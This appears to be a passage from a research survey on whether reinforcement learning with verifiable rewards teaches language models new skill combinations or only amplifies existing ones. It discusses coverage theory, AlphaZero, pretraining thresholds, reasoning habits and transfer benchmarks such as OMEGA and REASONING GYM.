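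The researchers also measured the success rate on each step separately and multiplied the rates. The product correlated with success on the whole problem at between 0.69 and 0.96. This is limited evidence that errors multiply, since longer problems lower both numbers and would produce a correlation even if the errors did not strictly multiply. The experiment does show that practice on single steps can be enough to make some longer problems solvable. But the training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some steps they had previously done well.

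The string experiment doesn't fit this account. A model that is right 90% of the time on single functions should score about 81% on combinations of two and 73% on combinations of three. The model trained on single functions scored below 25% on two and near zero on three, so it was failing to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics, where models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after reinforcement learning but usually could not solve problems that needed both.

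*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of practice directly. Instruction-tuned models carried out operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list. One version of each model trained on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. On test sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, practice on single operations improved performance little or not at all, while practice on sequences improved it considerably. The version trained on sequences was also about as good at single operations as the version trained only on those.

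The gap was largest for a tree that the model had to build in separate branches and then merge. All versions of the model were nearly perfect at the individual operations. But on larger trees, the version trained on single operations fell almost to zero, and the version trained on whole trees did better but also declined steeply.

A bound that He and colleagues prove helps to explain when single-step practice is enough:

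chance of failing the long task ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the error rate on single-step practice problems, and C measures how well those problems cover the situations that arise during the long task. If a ten-step task involves the same situations in the same proportions as the practice problems, C is 10, and an error rate of 1% guarantees a failure rate of at most 10%. If some situation is 20 times as common in the long task as in practice, C is at least 200, and at the same error rate the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the failure rate.

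This may explain why the results differ. The algebra problems repeat one operation, and each intermediate result looks like an ordinary starting element, so single-step practice covers most of what the model will encounter. Nested functions and mixed operations require the model to switch from one skill to another, which single-step practice never includes. This explanation is only plausible, though, because the studies also differ in their models and earlier fine-tuning.

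How the steps of a solution are arranged matters even when the number of steps stays the same. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents Countdown solutions as trees in which each branch is a smaller calculation. After reinforcement learning, the models could handle more numbers and tree shapes that were absent from training. But they learned shallow, balanced trees such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deep, lopsided ones, and they remained unreliable when most of the calculation was on the right-hand side, as in a − (b ÷ (c + d)). A formula that only multiplies the success rates of the steps would not capture this difference.

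### When the combination never succeeds

The starting model in the string experiment must have solved some pairs by itself, because rejection fine-tuning trained it on its own correct answers. Later studies used starting models with success rates closer to zero, and their results were less encouraging.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on a string of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Three models learned both operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that mixed them, even with 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, two of the models still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, averaged 48% over three runs.

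The training logs explain the exception. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. It had therefore found a few complete solutions to learn from, even though the test had detected none. The other two models could do with a little help. After 100 worked examples of mixed problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% on a single attempt, and GRPO raised this to 45%. (Models that had practiced only one of the operations stayed at zero without such examples.)

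Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found much the same with arithmetic on renamed numbers. Their model could solve individual problems, and they used reinforcement learning to train it on chains of three to five, where each answer is used in the next problem. The model improved substantially if supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two, but otherwise did not improve at all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues see a tension between this result and the string experiment. The results may differ partly because they began reinforcement learning with chains of three, while Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which a model is much more likely to get right by chance.

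Supervised training on a few combinations of skills can help a lot when chains are long. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% on chains of four string functions. A supervised warm-up on combinations reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%. The two stages together used half as much training as reinforcement learning alone.

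Reward training thus seems able to combine skills only where the model already combines some of them, by chance or from examples. The rewrite grammar fits this, since the pretrained model could occasionally solve problems at the easier levels. Training then built complete solutions at the hardest levels, where the model had none, starting from the simpler complete solutions it already had.

### What counts as new?

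Researchers disagree partly about what counts as "new". Wang and colleagues count a problem as newly solvable if the model failed all 128 attempts before training and succeeds at least 12.5% of the time afterwards. If training raises a model's success rate on each step of a five-step problem from 30% to 70%, its chance of solving the whole problem rises from 0.24% to 17%. Before training, the model would have had a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, so the problem would usually count as newly solvable.

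With 1,024 attempts, though, the base model had about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once. Yue and colleagues, who allowed that many attempts, would probably have counted the problem as one the base model could already solve, so the same measurements can lead to opposite conclusions.

Other researchers look at the procedure as well as the score. Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. Under this definition, a model that learns to nest functions it already knows has gained a new skill. Abdulsalam and colleagues also check that the steps are legitimate and were not in the training data. This check is more informative than a success rate, but researchers can seldom apply it outside an artificial language because they do not know what was in the pretraining data and have no complete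 list of valid steps.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues use the strictest standard and report that no new reasoning pattern emerged in their experiments. In one experiment, they used supervised training to teach a model two methods, working forward from the start of a problem and working backward from its result. The model initially picked between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the problem, and its score on harder problems rose from 47% to 96%. Models that knew only one method finished at 58% and 51%. Whether learning to choose between the methods counts as a new ability or a better use of old ones depends on how "new ability" is defined.

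Li and Liu (2026) propose a common vocabulary in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. A model's "accessible support" is what it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Elicitation, their term for amplification, stays within that support, while creation extends it. Rare solutions that appear with more sampling are in the "tail" of the support, and making them common is still elicitation. Other solutions are behind a "barrier" because reaching them takes a series of unlikely intermediate steps.

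They call this a free-energy account because the training objective has the same form as free energy in physics, with the reward acting as negative energy and the drift penalty β as temperature. Applied to a correct answer a and a wrong answer b, the formula that Wu and colleagues use for the best possible model becomes

log [π(a)/π(b)] = log [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + (r(a) − r(b))/β

with π₀ again the starting model. Suppose that b is initially 10,000 times as likely as a. The first term on the right is then about −9.2. With a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b, the correct answer becomes the more likely one as soon as β falls below about 0.11. A slightly weaker penalty can therefore cause a sudden jump in performance. Li and Liu rightly conclude that a large gain doesn't by itself show that training created anything.

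However, we can't use the formula to separate elicitation from creation. In the rewrite grammar, β was 0.001, so the last term equals 1,000, which is enough to overcome starting odds of more than 10⁴³⁰ to 1. If training matched the formula, almost any correct solution would become dominant. Training falls short of this because it can sample only a limited number of answers.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Li and Liu argue that crossing a barrier takes something besides the reward, such as search, credit for intermediate steps or outside tools. The grammar experiment used none of these, yet practice on easier problems changed what the model wrote on harder ones, where it went from finding no solutions in 1,024 attempts to finding some in 16. Li and Liu's definition counts this as creation if the number of attempts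 allowed is between 16 and 1,024.

Other disagreements are about facts, and experiments could settle them. One is whether more reliable steps are enough to explain success on long problems. Researchers could measure how often a model gets a step right in the middle of a long problem, as well as in isolation, and check whether those rates account for the result. Another is whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills when its earlier training contained no combinations. To answer that, researchers would have to count complete successes on the training problems before training starts. A study that reported only Gemma's score of zero on the test would have missed the six problems out of 2,000 that it solved.

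## How much must pretraining supply before rewards can work?

In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero started from random play and within 24 hours reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, without learning from any human games. The language models in the experiments so far had all been trained on a large amount of text before the rewards began. Comparing the two cases helps show what language models need the text for.

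### Chess without human games

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started AlphaZero with a neural network whose parameters were random. For each position, the network output a probability for every move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move, the program looked ahead with 800 simulations, favoring moves that the network rated highly and moves that the search had rarely tried. The program played both sides of every game, and a win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Training then pushed the network's estimates toward the actual results and its move probabilities toward the search's choices.

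Every position in AlphaZero's training supplied a detailed target, whereas GRPO gives all the tokens of an attempt the same advantage. Even with these targets, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, using 5,000 specialized processors. It passed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours, and the finished version lost none of 100 games against it. Shogi and Go each needed a separate network and more than 20 million games.

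AlphaZero could learn from rewards starting as a beginner partly because every game produced a result. Silver and colleagues stopped chess and shogi games that went on too long and counted them as draws. The program also set the probability of illegal moves to zero, so even random play followed the rules of chess. A chess position usually offers only a few dozen legal moves.

It also mattered that AlphaZero played against itself. Its opponent was always at its own level, so every decisive game had a winner however badly both sides had played. A beginner facing Stockfish would have lost almost every game. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) presents self-play as a way for a program to generate its own training examples. The examples get harder as the player improves, without anyone having to design a curriculum.

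Even if only one random game in twenty had a winner, the first 1% of the chess training, or 440,000 games, would contain 22,000 wins and as many losses.

If a language model with random parameters is asked to write the Fibonacci function, it picks each token more or less at random from a vocabulary of, say, 100,000. If a correct function takes 30 tokens, there are 10¹⁵⁰ possible answers of that length. Even if 10²⁴ of them pass the tests, an attempt has a 1 in 10¹²⁶ chance of success. Partial credit wouldn't help, because almost none of the failures would run.

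The random model is more likely to guess very short answers. For example, the sum of the primes below 20 is 77. If "77" is a single token, writing it and stopping takes two tokens, so the model would answer correctly about once in ten billion attempts. But rewarding that answer would only teach the model to write 77.

Yue and colleagues put the number of possible move sequences in Go at about 10⁷⁶⁸, and the number of possible answers from a language model at about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Both spaces are too large to search exhaustively, so size can't be the whole explanation. How easily a beginner runs into a reward matters more. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model needs pretraining to reach rewards at all. Pretraining steers the model away from useless attempts, somewhat as the ban on illegal moves did for AlphaZero, so most of what it writes is at least a sensible attempt.

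AlphaZero also had a large advantage from the start, a perfect simulator of each game. DeepMind (2018) describes its algorithms as given only the basic rules of a game, but the search used those rules to work out the consequences of any move it considered. Few tasks outside games come with such a simulator.

Some researchers have used rewards during pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such methods, in which the model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next token or sentence of a document. The reward depends on whether the prediction matches the document. The answers still come from human text, so these methods don't test whether a language model could learn from rewards alone.

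### The cost of a rare success

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a lower limit on how many answers an algorithm must sample to learn a task. Up to a constant factor, the number T is at least

T ≳ min{C, exp(R/β)}

R is the largest possible reward, and β is again the weight of the drift penalty. C is the coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the best model that the penalty allows raises the probability of any answer relative to the starting model. Foster and colleagues describe it informally as the number of answers one has to draw from the starting model to get a high reward by chance.

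For a pass-or-fail score and a weak penalty, C is about 1 divided by the starting model's success rate. This follows from the formula Wu and colleagues use for the best possible model. If the starting model succeeds once in a million attempts, learning takes on the order of a million samples. For the random model on the Fibonacci function, the figure is 10¹²⁶.

A strong penalty limits how good the trained model can be, even though it seems to make learning easier. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, exp(R/β) is only about 22,000, even for the random model. The best model possible under this penalty would be at most 22,000 times as likely as the starting model to write a correct function, so its chance of doing so would still be about 1 in 10¹²².

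Foster and colleagues count separately the answers an algorithm samples and the answers it sends to the verifier. A method that deliberately searches for informative answers can work with few scored answers, even when coverage is poor. But the limit on sampling remains, because the method still has to find those informative answers. The distinction matters when scoring is expensive, for example when each attempt needs a laboratory test.

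The theorem covers a simplified model, roughly a network in which training changes only the last layer. It also describes a worst case, with one prompt and one hidden answer that earns a high reward, so there is no easier version to practice on. The star networks and the rewrite grammar in the earlier experiments had easier versions, and practicing on those made solutions to the harder problems more likely. A curriculum of that kind is a way around the theorem's limit.

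Exploring a solution step by step may be another. Under some extra assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm that explores one token at a time depends on how well the starting model covers individual tokens rather than whole answers. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, each token is easy to find even though the whole solution is practically out of reach.

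In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study how pretraining produces coverage. They measure the share of the data made up of answers that are at least N times less likely under the model than in the data. A smaller share means better coverage. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when one draws N answers from the model and keeps the best. For GRPO, they write only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

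Pretraining progress is usually measured by how well a model predicts the next token, but this is a poor guide to how well rewards will work. In an experiment on reasoning about graphs, the model's overall match to the data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse. A developer who picks the best predictor may therefore not get the model that will gain most from rewards.

Chen and colleagues assume that the pretraining data already contain good answers to the task with a reasonable probability, and they see little hope for coverage otherwise. This assumption excludes objectives without precedent in those data.

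Pretraining can also easily miss rare patterns. Chen and colleagues consider a simple model that only has to learn how often one event happens. Suppose the event has a 1 in 1,000 chance and the data contain 1,000 cases. There is a 37% chance that the event never appears, in which case the model gives it a probability of zero. The model still scores very well on the coverage measure, because it misses only 0.1% of what the data would contain in the long run. A good average over a large corpus can therefore hide the complete absence of a pattern that an unusual objective needs.

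A language model does better than this toy example because it can combine parts it already has into answers it has never seen. The theory doesn't predict when that works, so the evidence has to come from experiments that control which parts the model starts with.

### Missing operations and missing combinations

Qu ran the most direct test, using the two operations on digit strings described earlier, rotation and adding three to the first digit. The test compared models that had learned both operations with models that had learned only rotation. Qu also trained some models of each kind on 100 or 300 worked examples that mixed the two operations. All the models then received the same GRPO training, which rewarded an answer only if every intermediate string was correct. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved on a single attempt, before and after GRPO.

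| What the model learned first | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, 300 mixed examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| Both operations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, 100 mixed examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both operations, 300 mixed examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

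Every model that could solve any test problems before reinforcement learning improved. Of the models that had solved none in 64 attempts per problem, only Gemma with both operations solved any afterward. It had found a few complete solutions on the training problems.

The models that learned rotation and studied 300 mixed examples had seen the addition only inside worked examples. When Qu asked them to perform it alone, they were right at most 1% of the time. Yet they used it correctly in some longer solutions, and GRPO made those solutions much more common. So testing skills separately can miss one that a model can use only in a particular setting.

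Rewards alone never taught a model the missing operation. This is a little surprising, because the addition changes only one of the five digits, so a model that kept the other four and guessed the new one would be right about one time in ten. Fine-tuning on rotation had probably made the models' answers too uniform to include such guesses.

Qu proposes three regimes. In the amplification regime, the model can carry out every step and sometimes completes the task, so ordinary reward training is enough. In the composition-limited regime, the model can carry out every step but almost never completes the task, so it needs worked examples that combine the steps, easier problems, or rewards for intermediate steps. In the acquisition-limited regime, the model can't carry out at least one of the steps, and it needs demonstrations or further pretraining before rewards are likely to do much.

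Qu suggests measuring a model's pass@k on complete problems and its success rate on the weakest step to determine which of these regimes it is in before training. Another test is to give the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measure how often it can finish. If a little help raises the success rate a lot, the model's difficulty is probably in assembling the solution. However, someone must already know the steps, and nobody knows them for a truly new kind of solution.

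Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not establish that testing the steps adds anything to counting complete solutions, but one comparison hints that it might. Before GRPO, the Gemma model with rotation and 300 mixed examples solved 2% of the test problems within 64 attempts, while the Gemma model with both operations and no examples solved none. Yet after GRPO, the model with both operations reached 48% and the other only 23%. A single pair of models is weak evidence, but the result makes sense if a few lucky successes help a model more when it already has both operations.

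### The edge of competence

Qu's experiment used models pretrained on web data of unknown content. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated the whole corpus, so they could control how much the rewarded problems differed from the pretraining data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems, each with 2 to 10 operations. A program built each problem as a network of quantities that depend on one another, then wrote it up as a story, for example about the animals in a zoo. An answer counted as correct only if all its steps were correct too.

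After pretraining, the model could solve nearly all problems of familiar length within 128 attempts. It solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then used GRPO to train separate copies of the model, each on problems from a different range of lengths.

On problems of familiar length, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems it used for training. On longer problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128, by up to 42 percentage points. These gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model could almost never solve. They disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

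Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence". They recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and choosing new ones as it improves. Over several rounds, problems that were once too hard come within reach.

The base model's failures on long problems probably weren't due only to accumulated errors on individual operations. A model that gets each operation right 70% of the time, independently, would solve 97% of ten-operation problems within 128 attempts and still about 45% of fifteen-operation ones. Over the same range, the base model went from solving nearly all problems to almost none. Problems longer than any in the corpus seem to have caused an additional difficulty, which practice on problems just past that length corrected.

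The researchers think their result reconciles the conflicting studies of RLVR. Pretraining covers school mathematics well, so Yue and colleagues found amplification in that subject, while Yuan and colleagues found new combinations in a task that pretraining had hardly touched. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why trained models failed on some problems that their base models could solve. Overtraining on easy problems explains that better.

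A second experiment varied the setting of the stories. The corpus contained problems of every length up to 20 operations in one setting, but at most a small share of two-operation problems in another. GRPO then rewarded both settings equally, at all lengths. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the corpus, GRPO failed to transfer the model's skills to it. At 1%, the trained model could solve even 20-operation problems in the second setting, and pass@128 rose by 60 points in the best case.

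One percent of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million tokens. The failure at 0.1% is surprising, because moving from a zoo to a school changes only the wording. It probably happened because the model had read nothing except these problems, so it had barely met the words of the second setting. A model trained on the web already knows about zoos and schools. The experiment is good evidence that some exposure has to come first, but its 1% threshold probably doesn't apply to larger models.

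Zhang and colleagues also tried using part of the training computation for more next-token prediction, on problems near the edge of the model's competence, before starting GRPO. With the same total computation, this did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than GRPO alone. In a related result, Abdulsalam and colleagues found that rewards produced shortcuts in their rewrite grammar only after pretraining had included enough steps in sequence.

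### Rewards after a little pretraining

Bansal and colleagues tested how early in pretraining a model can learn from rewards. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then applied GRPO directly to these copies, rewarding correct final answers.

GRPO already worked after 4 billion tokens of pretraining. It raised the model's single-attempt score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from about 2% to about 18%. A common rule of thumb for a model of this size is about 20 billion tokens, so its pretraining was far from complete. From 10 billion tokens on, GRPO alone did about as well on a single attempt as supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, even though it used no worked solutions.

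The early results are less solid than the later ones. For some copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens, GRPO improved the model in some runs and not in others. Bansal and colleagues report the runs that improved, so 18% is what such an early model can reach and not what one should expect of it. Part of the gain may also come from learning the answer format, which the training rewarded. (The researchers did show the untrained model eight worked examples in its prompt to help it with this.)

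Four billion tokens is early in training only by the standards of language models. If the mixture was even, the model had trained on about 800 million tokens of mathematics by then, the equivalent of several thousand textbooks. Grade-school arithmetic must have been among the best-covered subjects in that material.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, GRPO applied directly to the saved copies did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning than it had on GSM8K. Bansal and colleagues tried three remedies. A model four times as large scored higher before and after GRPO, but gained no more from it. Sampling more answers per problem did not change the final result. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining substantially increased the gains from GRPO. The pretraining data seems to have mattered more than the model's size or the amount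 of sampling, at least within the small range they tested.

They also found that GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when they applied it directly to a pretrained model. After supervised fine-tuning on the same problems, GRPO still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the narrowing reported by other researchers comes from the supervised stage. That stage can't explain all of it, because Yue and colleagues saw narrowing in mathematics models that had gone straight from pretraining to GRPO. Those models' pretraining data might have included similar solutions, which would have much the same effect as fine-tuning. Thirty-two attempts is also too few to settle the matter, since many of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed only at higher numbers of attempts.

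A base model's pass@k predicted its pass@k after GRPO well. This agrees with the coverage theory and Qu's results, and it means developers can test a base model using little compute before they commit to training.

### Habits that make attempts productive

But two models with similar starting scores can learn at very different rates. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with low scores. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

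The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning a failed approach (backtracking), setting an intermediate goal, and working backward from the target. Qwen had all four before reinforcement learning, and used them much more than Llama did. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters seldom backtracked. Qwen's scores began to rise sharply around step 30, as its answers grew longer and contained more checking and backtracking.

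To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on another language model's Countdown answers, which displayed the habits, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen, even when the example answers displayed the habits but were all wrong. When the examples contained only filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not explain the improvement.

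Backtracking makes rewards easier to find because it lets a model try several ideas in one answer. Suppose each idea has a 10% chance of working. If the model stops after its first idea, it succeeds 10% of the time. If it can recognize a failure and try up to ten independent ideas, it succeeds about 65% of the time.

Backtracking is useful when the model can recognize a failure. In Countdown, that takes only arithmetic. A model pursuing a strange objective may be unable to tell whether an idea has worked until the verifier scores it, which makes backtracking much less useful.

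When the examples displayed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened the two that helped earn rewards, checking and backtracking, and weakened the other two. Later in training, the rewards led Qwen to stop commenting on its errors and simply list one candidate after another until it found the answer, which was all the game required.

The example answers were all about Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried a more general way to instill the habits. They continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages selected because they displayed these habits, and Llama again progressed as much as Qwen. This is encouraging for objectives without precedent, because a model can learn how to search from a corpus that contains nothing about what it will later search for.

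Gandhi and colleagues' results show that models with similarly low starting scores can differ greatly in how much they improve. They also say the habits are necessary for this kind of improvement, but tests of two small models on one game can't establish that, and a model might learn to search in some way that their four categories miss.

### Learning to use a dictionary

Habits and skills can transfer from one task to another, but some tasks also need particular facts. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate languages for which little text exists, including several varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland. Each prompt contained reference material for the sentence: dictionary entries, a few translated examples and, where available, passages from a grammar book. The reward,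 from 0 to 1, measured how many short sequences of characters a translation shared with the correct one.

Qwen3-4B-Base's reward rose to 0.68 during GRPO training when the prompt included all the reference material, and to 0.62 when it included everything but the dictionary. With no reference material, the reward levelled off at about 0.29 within 50 steps, close to the untrained model's reward.

Unlike in the zero-reward failures, the model had a graded score to learn from on nearly every attempt, because almost any translation shares some characters with the right one. It still made little progress without the reference material.

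The researchers then tested the model on translation into five languages that had played no part in the training, such as Kalamang, a language of Papua. With reference material, the model's average score was 0.27, compared with 0.18 before GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning on correct translations had brought it *down* to 0.09, even though the same fine-tuning did better than GRPO on the languages used for training. Without reference material, the GRPO-trained model averaged only 0.12, slightly below the untrained model's 0.13. So the rewards had mainly improved the model's use of the material. (The five languages were new to the reward training, but Wolof and Guarani have millions of speakers and almost certainly appear somewhere in the pretraining text.)

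Most of the improvement came from giving the model the reference material, which consisted of a dictionary, translated examples and grammar passages. When translating into Kalamang, the model scored 0.15 without the material and 0.26 with it before GRPO training, and 0.35 with it afterwards. The dictionary and the translated examples each made a large difference, but the grammar passages made hardly any, which suggests that the model was matching words and phrases more than it was applying rules.

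Training with rewards did improve scores without reference material when the test languages were close relatives of the training languages. On two held-out varieties of Romansh, the score without any material rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The model may have picked up vocabulary that the varieties share, or learned to make better use of the Italian and French it knew from pretraining.

Each model also trained on the sentences only once, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a much longer run could teach vocabulary through the score alone, though very slowly. AlphaZero rediscovered the twelve most common human chess openings by playing, because the rules of chess determine which moves are good. But a model can't work out the Kalamang word for "strong" by reasoning, so it has to read the word somewhere or guess until the score goes up.

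## Do skills trained on invented games and puzzles carry over to other tasks?

The translation models became better at using a dictionary, which helped them with languages that weren't in the training. If rewards often have this effect, training on some objectives builds goal-neutral competence, an ability that can serve any objective. Otherwise, each run teaches a separate skill, and each new objective needs its own run.

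Researchers study this by training a model on one set of tasks and testing it on another. The result depends a lot on how the two sets differ. It can also be misleading, because a model that has only learned to present its answers properly will score higher almost everywhere.

### Programs that simulate bouncing balls

Sun and colleagues, who ran the Manufactoria experiments, also compared several kinds of novelty in a single experiment. In their bouncing-ball task, the model writes a program that calculates where objects inside a polygon will be at a given time, and the researchers checked the positions against a standard physics engine. Bouncing-ball programs are a popular informal test of language models, so the task wasn't new, but the researchers could control how the test problems differed from the training problems.

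The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,000 problems from each of six families, all at the lowest difficulty. Each family added one complication: a rotating object, a rotating container, a moving container, gravity, several containers or several objects. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test. The table shows the share of test problems the model solved after 300 training steps.

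| Test problems | Solved |
|---|---|
| Same families, same difficulty | 70–85% |
| Same families, one level harder | 50–75% |
| Same families, two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Same families, three levels harder | Below 10% |
| Two families combined | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion | Near zero |

The harder levels have features such as faster objects and polygons with more sides. More frequent collisions give small errors more chances to build up, so part of the decline may come from numerical precision. Much stronger models also struggled with these levels. On problems with several objects, GPT-5 solved about 80% at the lowest level but only about 10% two levels up, which is below the trained model's range at that level.

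The combinations are the most encouraging result. Before training, the model solved almost none of them, and the training never combined two families. A program that has to get two complications right, each with a 70–85% chance, should succeed 49–72% of the time. The actual scores were within that range, so combining the skills added little or no difficulty. In the string experiment by Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, skill with single functions did not carry over to pairs.

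The failures on new motion, such as an endless vertical bounce, are harder to interpret. They may reflect flaws in the programs more than a lack of creativity, because an accurate general simulator should handle a vertical bounce without special treatment. Sun and colleagues instead see them as failures to discover a new principle.

### Combining skills in mathematics

*OMEGA*, an earlier benchmark from much of the same team, found far weaker results when skills had to be combined. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time, generated from templates whose problems each required one method. When they trained it on two skills separately and then tested it on problems that needed both, accuracy usually rose by no more than about 6 percentage points. In one case, training had raised accuracy on one of the separate skills by nearly 70 points.

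Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to how the skills combine. They argue that the model can combine programming skills by merging two pieces of code, but has to invent new steps of reasoning to combine mathematical ones.

One *OMEGA* problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The training problems covered greatest common divisors of whole numbers, and real roots of polynomials. The only real root of the first polynomial is 1, and those of the second are 2 and −2, so a model that compares the real roots will conclude that the polynomials have no common factor. But the first is (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and the second is (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. The trained skill misleads the model here, whereas code for a moving container doesn't interfere with code for gravity.

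The explanation is plausible, but other differences between the experiments could also account for the result. The bouncing-ball experiment used a newer model and trained it on six skills at once, with six times as many problems. Writing a program is also different from working out an answer by hand. Pretraining text includes many programs that somebody has extended with a new feature, so the model may have had a lot of practice at this kind of combination before reinforcement learning began.

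*OMEGA* suggests that reinforcement learning overfits to patterns within each skill. For the two most successful pairs of skills, training on each skill added 7.5 and 15 points to scores on problems that combined them. Replacing one of the trained skills with a neighbouring one made the gains much smaller, and replacing both often eliminated them or turned them into losses.

Transfer to harder problems also varied by subject. After training on the two lowest levels of a logic puzzle, the model improved by 61 points on those levels and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors of whole numbers, the score on the fifth level stayed at 3% even after training on the first four.

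*OMEGA* also includes problems that look like the training problems but require a different method. For example, the model might train on counting, case by case, the five-letter words it can make from a few letters. A test problem then asks for the number of words of length n, given n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Here it is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that would need n copies of one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

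After training, accuracy on such problems was mostly at or near zero. Accuracy on one set rose by 10 points, but only because the old method still worked on its simpler problems. On another set, about the rank of matrices, the untrained model had solved 70% of the problems that required an unusual method. Training on ordinary problems raised accuracy on those by 56 points but lowered accuracy on the unusual ones by 30, because the rewards made the model more reliable with the familiar method and less likely to use the alternative.

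### More kinds of task or more problems of each kind?

Training a model on one or two skills is unlikely to teach it anything beyond those skills. Several groups have therefore built large collections of programs that generate and score tasks. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released more than 100 such programs in *REASONING GYM* and used them to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters.

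They first trained the model on tasks from one category and tested it on another task from the same category. Accuracy on the new task rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra and from zero to 3.3% in games. They suggest that training created an entirely new ability in games, but 3.3% is only about five correct answers out of 150.

Training on one category also helped with others. A model trained on algorithmic tasks improved from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry. A model trained on games reached 45.6% in algebra. It had made little progress on the games themselves, so it can't have been applying game skills to algebra.

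Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format. The training reward included up to 0.2 for presenting the answer properly, in addition to 1.0 for getting it right. The tests counted only accuracy, but a scoring program can miss a correct answer that is in the wrong place. This makes the untrained model's 0.8% in geometry look suspicious, since the same model solved 48.5% of the competition problems in MATH. Stojanovski and colleagues did not train a comparison model on format alone, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement was in reasoning.

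Results on outside benchmarks were mixed. Training on the generated mathematics tasks raised the Qwen model's MATH score to 58.2%, but a Llama model of the same size gained only 1.1 points. Both gained half a point on grade-school word problems, which is within the margin of error. Training on algebra or on games lowered accuracy on ARC grid puzzles from 6.5% to a little over 4%.

In *RLVE*, Zeng and colleagues tested whether training on more tasks improves accuracy on new ones. They set aside 50 of their 400 environments for testing and trained copies of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones, and training was otherwise identical. For all four models, training on a larger set led to higher accuracy on the 50 held-out environments.

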